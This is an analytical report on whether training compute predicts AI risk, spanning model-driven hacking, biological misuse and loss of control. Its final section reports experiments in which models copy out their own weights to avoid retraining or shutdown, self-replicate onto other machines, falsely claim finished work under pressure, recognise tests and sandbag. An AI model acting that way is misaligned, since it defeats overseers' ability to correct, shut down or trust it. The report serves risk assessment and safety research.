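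GPT-5.6 Sol had done better than any other model on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, yet it failed on Zero Energy. Kimi K3 was well behind the leaders on The Last Ones, so it would very probably fail on Zero Energy too. At the end of 2026, the newest frontier models can thus break into a class of better-defended networks on their own under test conditions, and no open-weight model has been shown to do the same.

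Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cited a lag of four to six months and said that open models would probably have abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. In July, AISI had warned that its study could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They have since repeated part of it. Kimi K3 completed a run of The Last Ones, and GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in Anthropic's tests. These results make Haigh's forecast plausible for open models. It is less clear that the forecast holds for models trained with less compute, because the open model that catches up with Astra may take far more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

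### Smaller models

AISI's lag study and the joint assessment did not include any model that fits on a consumer machine. The penetration-testing site dualuse has tested V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's V4 models, on breaking into simulated applications such as a bank and a web shop. V4-Flash worked capably without help but did not reach a full exploit in any scenario. It still did much better than DeepSeek V3.2, which had made almost no progress. V4-Pro alone did not raise the best open-weight result much, but combining it with GLM 5.1 did, so an attacker may get more from several models than from the best one.

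Criminals and spies have already used small open-weight models, though for simpler work. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that it linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. Once on a victim's computer, LameHug used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to write commands for collecting information and documents. At four bits per parameter, the model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, so a good home computer can run it, although LameHug accessed it through an online service. Alibaba would have had to train the model on about 52 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold.

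A month later, the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b to write its scripts as it ran. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and it has no known victims.

In both programs, the model wrote short pieces of code that a competent programmer could have prepared in advance. Generating this code while the program runs may make the malware harder to recognise or help it adapt to an unfamiliar computer. But people had to plan the operation and, in LameHug's case, get the program onto the victim's machine.

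### The espionage campaign with Claude

The attackers in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 relied on AI much more heavily. Anthropic judged that they were working for the Chinese state. They used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including scouting networks, testing for weaknesses and sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers down. These figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and outsiders could not check them.

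Because Claude was closed, Anthropic could detect the campaign and ban the accounts, but open-weight models may now be good enough for similar work. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September 2025, two months before it released Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's ranges, so by June 2026 anyone with suitable hardware could run a model that was probably at least as capable an attacker as the one in the campaign. Judging by GLM-5, GLM-5.2's pre-training compute was also below the European threshold. The attackers supplied targets, experience and their own software around the model, so access to such a model would not be enough to repeat the campaign.

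Skilled users can already get good results from open models on live systems. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in the networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. But professionals ran these tests with permission, and finding a weakness is only the start of an attack.

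It is difficult to tell how much compute was used to train the models behind more recent attacks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but does not name the models.

### What would make an attack catastrophic

None of these known cases comes close to California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. Stealing documents from a few organisations can be very damaging, but it rarely kills anyone.

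A cyberattack could become catastrophic if it reached equipment that people's lives depend on, such as power stations, water treatment or hospital systems. AISI tests for this with "Cooling Tower", a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. AISI's July study doesn't describe any open model completing it. An attacker who could complete all seven steps would still be some way from causing a disaster, because operators can often switch to manual control, and doing lasting damage takes knowledge of the particular plant.

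The other way is to attack a very large number of organisations at once. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and, by a White House estimate, caused about $10 billion in damage. Its makers had no language model, but they had the resources of a state, and a single break-in at the software supplier gave them access to thousands of networks.

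An attacker with a cheap model could make up for some of those resources by trying many networks. Suppose each run costs $85, as a run with Opus does, and one in ten succeeds, as with Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. The attacker could then try 10,000 networks for $850,000 and succeed against 1,000 of them. In practice, far fewer attempts would succeed, because the attacker must first get into each network, and many have some monitoring. Defenders would also learn from the first victims and warn the rest. But a human team that needed 20 hours per network would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years, to make the same attempts.

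The NCSC judged in 2025 that the spread of AI tools was highly likely to make more states and other groups able to break into networks, and that the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure would give them more to attack. How much a frontier model adds to that danger depends on the target. A small hospital with old software and nobody watching its network at night resembles The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 may be good enough to attack it. A national grid operator has stronger defences than Zero Energy, including staff on duty, and has industrial equipment behind those defences. No model is publicly known to have completed a test that resembles such a target, and only closed frontier models have succeeded in the tests that come closest.

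## Biological attacks: language models and specialised biological models

Nobody can safely test a biological attack the way evaluators test cyberattacks, by letting a model attack a simulated company network. The evidence instead comes from exam questions, laboratory trials with harmless materials, and published research on tools for legitimate biology, each of which covers only part of what an attacker would have to do.

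### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models and biological AI models pose different dangers. Language models can explain existing knowledge, help with planning, and suggest why an experiment failed, so they may help less skilled people make known biological weapons. Biological AI models, which developers train mainly on DNA, RNA or protein data, can predict how a molecule will behave or design a new one. Few people know how to use them, but they may enable experts to make more dangerous biological agents, possibly worse than any found in nature.

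Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had a virologist with a doctorate and still failed to produce a working biological weapon. Sandbrink thinks a language model might have corrected some of the virologist's mistakes, although the cult failed for other reasons too. A model that designs new proteins would have been of little use to the cult, which couldn't make a known agent work. A state weapons programme already employs specialists, so it would gain more from better designs than from explanations.

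If language models and specialised biological models both improve, more people can carry out more harmful biological attacks. Sandbrink called many of these risks speculative in 2023. Training compute might predict the danger from one kind of model but not the other, so each kind requires separate evidence.

### How the biology tests work

The best-known test of language models in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025 by the research organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its 322 questions cover troubleshooting virology experiments and carrying out procedures, and often include an image. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that the question writers wanted practically relevant problems whose answers could not be found online. Many draw on tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists rarely write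 down. The test excludes overtly hazardous material.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts when both answered the same questions.

The low human scores partly reflect strict marking. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose a question has five statements and a biologist judges each of them correctly 80% of the time. The chance of getting the whole question right is

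0.8^5 ≈ 33%

At 90% accuracy per statement, the score rises to 59%. A model can therefore score nearly twice as high as an expert even if it is only moderately better at judging individual statements.

### Scores by date and by compute

Scores have risen quickly. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and the top score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full test, higher than every expert who had taken it. Frontier models have also surpassed the human experts on SecureBio's public dashboard of results, which covers more than three years and nine companies.

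This trend does not show the effect of training compute alone, because newer models usually also have better training data and reason for longer. Comparing models with known training compute on the same questions is more useful.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an early comparison of models on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. All the models scored above the average human baseline of 40%, and o3 scored highest. That baseline is well above the VCT's 22.1%, so scores on the two sets of questions are not comparable. By August 2025, gpt-oss-120b had therefore passed the 40% baseline with about half the training compute of the European threshold.

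The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the American open-weight model developer Reflection AI, gives a wider comparison of Beam with twelve other open-weight models. It uses the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a set of 200 questions from SecureBio about routine laboratory work. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula.

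| Model | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Molecular biology score |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert reference | — | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 2.6 × 10^24, if trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro | 47.7% |
| Beam | 3.3 × 10^24 | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | no known figure | 56.2%, in SecureBio's own test |
| Kimi K3 | above 10^25 if trained on more than about 16 trillion tokens | 59.3% |

More compute seems to help. Kimi K3 has eight times as many active parameters as V4 Flash and scored almost 12 points higher. But if every question had five statements, V4 Flash would judge about 86% of the statements correctly and Kimi K3 about 90%. All thirteen open-weight models beat the expert reference.

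The same thirteen models scored between 48.3% and 61% on another SecureBio test, which covers practical work with human pathogens of particular concern. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% when SecureBio tested it. The two organisations may have set up the models differently, so small differences between their results mean little. Even so, the gap between models trained with less compute and frontier models looks much narrower here than it did on exploit-building, where Kimi K3 never reached the last stage. One likely reason is that building an exploit takes many correct steps in a row, while answering a question about a failed experiment takes one good judgement.

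Beam may be less of a low-compute model than its pre-training figure suggests. Reflection AI also trained it by reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, each capable of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. At a tenth of that speed, the chips would have performed about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total close to the European threshold of 10^25. Because the true total could be above or below that threshold, V4 Flash and gpt-oss-120b are safer examples of models below it with more knowledge of laboratory biology than the typical expert.

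Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. That is a reasonable way to judge what one release adds. But if every developer applies it, each new model can pass by being only slightly more capable than the last, and no developer is accountable for the total increase in risk.

The public can also get less help from the closed models than their scores suggest. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the external filter for biological content switched off. On the human-pathogen test, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. A less capable open-weight model that answers may be more useful to an attacker than a closed model that refuses.

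### From good answers to laboratory work

A language model's answers are useful only if people can act on them. The evidence so far suggests that language models help novices much more with tasks done at a computer than with laboratory work.

In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) cite this result in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* as a sign that language models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

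Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of physical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. The first group, of 76 people, could use ordinary internet resources but no language models. The second, of 77, could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how to do it.

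Five tasks together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If language models had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would probably have found no statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Novices using the models of mid-2025 probably gain a modest benefit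 and are unlikely to gain a very large one.

Participants who had help from models did best on tasks that a model could explain step by step. In the most successful of these, 69% of the group with models reached the goal, compared with 55% of the other group. Participants did worse when the models had to work out exactly which materials to order, because the models often got this wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

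These results fit Sandbrink's distinction between kinds of tacit knowledge. A language model can pass on undocumented tricks that someone could put into words, and can combine knowledge from several specialities. It helps much less with physical skills such as pipetting, which may be better learned by watching someone else do the work.

The trial did not include a low-compute model, and no published laboratory trial has compared models trained with little compute against the largest ones. But the frontier models of mid-2025 roughly indicate what later open-weight models can do. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the month the trial ended. If ability in biology roughly follows general ability, novices can now get help of similar quality from a downloadable model pre-trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Judging by the trial,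 that help would make a modest difference to most of them.

The trial cannot show how much newer frontier models would help, or how much any model helps a trained biologist. Someone who already has the physical skills can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. SecureBio's experts thought GPT-5.5's refusals would probably limit how much it helps novices, but that it might still help experienced people identify obstacles and plan their research.

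### The compute behind biological AI models

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released with its partners in February 2025, is one of the largest biological AI models. It learns to predict the next base in a DNA sequence in much the same way as a language model predicts the next token in a text. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion bases:

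6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about two-thirds of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 and less than a quarter of the European threshold, but 22 times the 10^23 threshold for biological models in President Biden's now-revoked executive order.

The lower American threshold also covered very few tools. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead found only three publicly known models in 2024 that appeared to exceed it. One was ESM3, a protein model whose developer, EvolutionaryScale, reported using about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version. In one test, ESM3 designed a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Chan and colleagues report an estimate that evolution would have needed hundreds of millions of years to produce a protein that different.

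Halstead expects compute to be a less reliable guide to danger for biological tools than for language models, because biological tools do very different jobs from one another. A large language model learns about many subjects, so a regulator can infer something about its knowledge of biology from its general ability. A biological tool may do only one thing, such as predict the shape of a protein or how a mutation affects a virus. Its danger depends on that task and on the data its developers used.

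Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect people, which should make it less useful for designing such viruses than a model trained with the same compute on the full data. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites work by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and warns that users may be able to recover some of what developers filter out.

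### Thirteen tools of high concern

The most systematic survey of these tools is an index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. The researchers identified more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "Red" (high concern) and another 15 as "Amber" (needing individual follow-up).

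Eight of the 13 tools rated Red (61.5%) were fully open-source. Chan and colleagues note that the survey found no correlation between how much a tool could help with misuse and how easy it was to obtain. Developers were apparently no more likely to restrict access to the more worrying tools. Many academic biologists routinely publish their code and models, so users can usually run these tools without being monitored.

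*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains that the rating combines a tool's potential for misuse with its maturity and availability. It does not include training compute. Zakaria adds that developers can build many such tools with modest compute and open data. Halstead found only three models above 10^23 FLOP in 2024, so most of the 13 are probably below even the old American threshold. If so, the executive order would have covered Evo 2 and missed most of the tools that the survey rated more urgent.

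Lowering the threshold further would probably not solve this. A low enough threshold would cover large numbers of harmless research projects in many countries, and regulators would still have to work out what each tool does. Developers could also change the mix of a model's training data to dispute whether it was "primarily" biological. It would be more practical to start with what each tool does, as the index does, and then decide which ones to test.

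The index is a way of choosing tools for closer testing, so a Red rating is not evidence that anyone could use a tool to cause a pandemic. The 57 tools came from the advanced end of the field, so their ratings don't show that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. A tool that predicts one property of a virus may also be inaccurate, or the property may matter little without several others.

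### Viruses designed by a model

The strongest demonstration of what biological AI models can do came in 2025, when researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Chan and colleagues describe this as a shift from designing separate biological parts to designing whole working systems.

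The original Evo had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion DNA bases, using roughly 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about an eighth of the former American threshold for biological models and just over a thousandth of the European one. A model trained with very little compute can therefore help design a viable virus.

But the designs were based on one small, well-studied virus that cannot infect people. Some of the sequences differed substantially from known ones, but Chan and colleagues cite later work suggesting that the viable designs stay close to natural relatives. Other studies found that Evo 2's longer sequences fail to reproduce important features of natural genomes. Researchers also had to build and test the designs to find out which worked.

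Designing a new human pathogen would be much harder than designing these phages. The pathogen would have to copy itself in human cells, spread between people, cause serious disease and overcome existing immunity. Testing these properties would be difficult and dangerous, whereas the phage researchers could test their designs on bacteria. When Chan and colleagues wrote in September 2026, no published study had shown that an AI model could design a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. The phage results make this more plausible, but they don't show how soon it could happen.

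### General agents and specialised tools

Using a biological model normally takes knowledge of both biology and programming. The user has to choose a suitable tool, prepare the data, run the software and judge the result. A language model that can operate a computer might do much of this for them, so the two dangers that Sandbrink distinguished may increasingly occur together.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested this at RAND with seven language models, some closed and some open-weight. All seven could identify tools for a stated function, and many scored close to 80%. They did worse when the question described a realistic research problem and they had to work out which function was needed.

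The researchers then gave the models simple tasks with two tools, one of them ESM3. The models could operate both tools, but most could not consistently. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working on their own. More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help. The results suggest that a user needs less expertise than before to start a design project, but the tasks covered only the first steps, so they do not show that an agent could complete one.

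SecureBio has a similar test with nine tasks, ranging from planning a protein design to choosing the best results. The pre-release GPT-5.5 did about as well as other frontier models on the attempts it didn't refuse, but it refused most attempts on most tasks, which left few results to analyse. Sometimes it refused and then gave a partial solution.

A compute threshold can be misleading when an agent operates a specialised biological model. Suppose the agent took 10^26 FLOP to train and the biological model took 10^22. The biological model adds only 0.01% to the total training compute, but it may supply the one ability the agent lacks. A rule for large models would cover the agent, whose developer could monitor its use, but not the biological model. If the agent were instead open-weight and below the threshold, the rule would cover neither model.

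It is still unclear how much training compute the agent needs. Every model in the RAND test could choose suitable tools, so that step probably doesn't require the largest models. Long projects are more demanding, and the hacking tests suggest that frontier models lead most clearly on tasks that require many steps in sequence. This is a reason to think training compute will remain a better guide to how dangerous agents are than to how dangerous their tools are.

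The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing agents and tools together, because the combination may have abilities that neither has alone. It also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a tool are not enough, since an agent may ignore or disable them. The argument for joint testing is sound, but the Forum's advice that governments and tool developers should share the work deserves some caution, because its members include the largest AI developers.

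### Whether laboratory work is still the main obstacle

Sceptics think debates about compute and biology take for granted that AI models add much to the risk of an attack, which has not been shown for either language models or specialised biological models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public evidence on both. Its co-authors include Sara Hooker, who wrote the leading critique of compute thresholds.

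Peppin and colleagues point out that the information a language model could provide is only an early step in a biological attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and must then produce and release the agent. Studies that gave one group a language model and another only the internet had found no statistically significant improvement in people's plans. The largest, by OpenAI, had 100 participants. Most of the studies used the same outside contractor, and Peppin and colleagues accept that the studies were too limited to be conclusive.

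They argue that biological models often perform poorly in real-world use. For example, AlphaFold's predicted protein structures were less useful for drug design than directly measured structures. They expect biological models to improve more slowly and less predictably than language models, because good biological data is expensive and companies keep much of it private. They also consider compute thresholds impractical for biological models because these need so little compute to train.

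Evidence on biological models has since weakened their case. They wrote that engineering even a modified natural organism is difficult, but within a year researchers had produced working phages from AI-designed genomes. Their point about laboratory skill is better supported. The phage researchers were specialists with a laboratory, and the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues mostly failed despite having much better models than those used in the earlier studies.

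Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that a language model can put into words much of what such a project requires. They also asked three models from 2024 about producing a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that these models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

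One of the three, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, is a poor example of a low-compute model because its training compute was almost four times the European threshold. The 2026 scores are better evidence that models trained with less compute now have the same kind of knowledge.

Brent and McKelvey's test shows that the models could give accurate instructions, but it did not require anyone to follow them. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that following instructions is harder than getting them. The trial also lends some support to the view that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many people assume, because nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, and five of those nine had no language model. A determined person could spend years on the work instead of 39 sessions, or find someone who already had the skills.

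Those nine worked in a well-equipped laboratory with the materials already in stock. An attacker would have to obtain both without attracting attention, then work with something dangerous. Sandbrink and Halstead both recommend compulsory screening of DNA orders for this reason. Current screening relies heavily on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, so it will have to improve as AI models produce less familiar designs. But screening applies when a design is made into physical DNA, whether the attacker's help came from a frontier model, one trained with less compute or a textbook.

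## Loss of control

A loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, unlike hacking or a biological attack. The model must both tend to act against instructions and be capable enough to succeed while people respond. Operators can switch off a weak model that resists them, and a very capable model that never resists them poses no risk of this kind, however much damage a person could do with it.

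A crude formula separates propensity from capability:

expected losses of control = runs × chance of an attempt per run × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose people run a model a billion times and it tries to escape in one run in a million, or 1,000 times in total. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the expected number of escapes is 0.1. More training compute could raise the chance that an attempt succeeds without raising the rate of attempts, and might even lower that rate. Vanschoren notes that the EU's Code of Practice also lists a model's propensities as a separate source of risk, along with circumstances such as human oversight and access to tools.

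### Misalignment from narrow training

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. When asked unrelated questions, the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the training examples mentioned no such aims.

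Small models can also become broadly misaligned. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues deliberately produced such behaviour in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A model of that size takes up a quarter of a gigabyte at four bits per parameter. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on narrow material about medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of questions on other subjects.

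Schreiber and Goldstein tested for an effect of size in twelve open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences on subjects such as deception and power. When a sentence began with a betrayal of trust, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described an armed revenge killing.

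When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became clearly more misaligned in both of two training runs. Three other models did so in one run, and the rest in neither. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between the number of parameters and the severity of the effect was 0.67. Training on reckless medical advice instead made all twelve models misaligned, although the larger ones were again affected more. A small model can therefore become broadly misaligned if the training material is openly harmful. Insecure code, whose harm is less obvious, seems to have this effect reliably only in very large models.

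These correlations use total parameters, which are a poor guide to training compute. Llama 3.1 70B took about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the usual formula, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3, the predecessor of V3.1. Yet insecure code affected the Llama model in only one run. It also had no consistent effect on gpt-oss-120b, which took more compute than DeepSeek-V3 too. The study provides little evidence that compute has an effect and, with so few models, only weak evidence against one.

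A careful developer can often avoid this misalignment by stopping training early, because the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned in other ways. In five of the seven runs that produced the broader misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill the models were trained on. This is less reassuring for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune them and many people will not check for side effects.

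These experiments show that broad misalignment does not require a large training run and that someone could cause it by accident. They are much weaker evidence about how small models turn out after ordinary training, because the researchers chose harmful material to produce the effect. The researchers also measured what the models wrote, and a model that writes about taking over the world may be unable to plan or carry out a takeover.

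*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar point about research on deception. If experimenters give a model an aim that deception would serve, and it deceives, they learn that it can deceive but not that the aim arose within the model. This distinction matters less when someone who wants a rogue agent has an open-weight model, because that person can supply the aim.

### Whether deception grows with capability

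Operators can correct a model only if they know what it is doing, so deception makes a loss of control more likely. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), strategic deception requires a model to understand its situation, choose actions for their consequences, and represent what other people believe. Frontier models increasingly have all three abilities, so the ability to deceive probably improves with general capability, though how often models deceive may not follow the same trend.

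Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, measured deception with 1,532 pairs of tasks set in 28 professional fields, such as clinical trials and financial compliance. The two tasks in each pair contained the same facts, but one gave routine instructions and the other added pressure, a reward, weak checks or a conflict between goals. For example, a tool might return a message that a file did not exist, and an editor might warn that a missed deadline would mean replacement. The researchers counted it as deception if the model then claimed to have the file.

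All nine models in the study deceived more often under these inducements, in all three kinds of task. The table shows the rates for five of the models, first with neutral instructions and then with an inducement.

| Model | Reporting tool results | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19% → 78% | 7% → 44% | 51% → 99% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |
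| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5% → 27% | 2% → 11% | 33% → 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% → 67% | 13% → 28% | 55% → 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |

The two DeepSeek models allow the best comparison of training compute. V4-Pro's pre-training took almost four times as much compute as V4-Flash's, if both used the same number of tokens. When given inducements, the two models deceived about equally often on tool reports and long tasks, but the smaller V4-Flash deceived twice as often in coding. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 5, which is newer and more capable than Haiku 4.5, deceived about half as often on tool reports but more than twice as often in coding.

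So the study found no sign that deception rises steadily with capability or compute. A language model, Claude Fable 5, judged the answers, and it agreed with human volunteers on 97 of 100 sampled cases. The deception was also fairly mundane, consisting of false claims about finished work. Such claims can hide a serious failure, but they are very different from a plan to escape human control.

Whether a model tries to escape also depends heavily on its circumstances. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on Claude 3 Opus, a frontier model of 2024. Researchers fine-tuned the model on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, it copied out its own parameters in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In another study, more than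 half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure. An estimate of how often a model attempts escape under one set of instructions may therefore be badly wrong for another.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over. If larger models are better at recognising tests, safety results for them will be less trustworthy than results for small ones. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) reports that the ability to recognise tests rose smoothly with size across 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. The study excluded Alibaba's Qwen models because of anomalous results.

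*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) disputes that evaluation awareness rises smoothly with model size. Manek studied 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family the earlier study left out. He looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that separated test prompts from prompts in real use. A score of 0.5 means the pattern did no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it separated the two perfectly.

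Qwen 2.5 scored 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.79 at 3 billion, 0.69 at 7 billion and 0.73 at 32 billion. Google's Gemma 2 became worse with size, falling from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. The highest score, 0.87, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters.

A model may contain a detectable pattern that it cannot use. When Manek asked the models whether a situation was a test, that Llama model did no better than chance. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma was the most accurate, at 77%, while the 27-billion-parameter version got 51%. These results are good evidence against a single rule relating size to awareness in all small and medium-sized models. But Manek tested nothing above 32 billion parameters, so awareness could still be much greater in frontier models.

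Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, doesn't require a frontier model either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that open-weight models several generations behind the frontier could underperform subtly when told to. The institute also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for unprompted reasoning about underperforming and found none. In a few cases, a model recognized that it was being tested and acted differently. The search would have missed any model that underperformed without writing down its reasons.

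The evidence on propensity is therefore mixed, and very little of it measures training compute. Training material and circumstances seem to matter more than size. A regulator has no good reason to assume that a model trained with less compute behaves better or worse than one trained with more.

### Copying a model onto a prepared machine

Capability is easier to test. A model that can run copies of itself on other computers is harder to shut down, so researchers treat self-replication as an early sign that a model could escape control.

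In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University gave two open-weight models a scaffold and told them to replicate themselves on the same device. Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and Qwen2.5-72B did so in nine. Both models were below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Qwen2.5-72B has about 73 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which gives roughly 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training.

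The team then tested 32 models on a somewhat harder version of the task (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). Each model had to use supplied login details to obtain a second computing environment, move its files there, install missing software and start the copy. Eleven models succeeded at least once. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of trials, and the 14-billion-parameter version, which can run on a good home computer, succeeded in 30%.

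More capable models did better. The correlation between success and a general test score was 0.69, and no model below a certain score succeeded. We would expect this if training compute helps by raising general ability. It also suggests that the ability needed for this task was already modest by 2024.

The researchers, however, had prepared most of what an escaping model would have to find for itself. They supplied the login details and a machine with a suitable chip, the model's own files were in a known folder, and nobody was trying to stop it. A human administrator could do the same job by following a short manual, although the models had to work out the steps without one. In one failed trial in 2024, the system responded to a possible technical conflict by shutting down the program running its own model.

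Pan and colleagues also describe cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction after it discovered that people meant to shut it down. These cases are relevant to propensity, but they are not evidence of how often this would happen in normal use, because the researchers built the scenario to see whether it would happen.

### RepliBench

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers more of what an escaping model would need to do. Its 20 groups of tasks are divided among obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, installing a copy of the model on the new hardware and keeping it running. The tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

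On 11 of these groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two frontier models exceeded 60%. The best models did well on simplified versions of the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, but struggled to install copies on new machines and keep access to those machines. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without being noticed.

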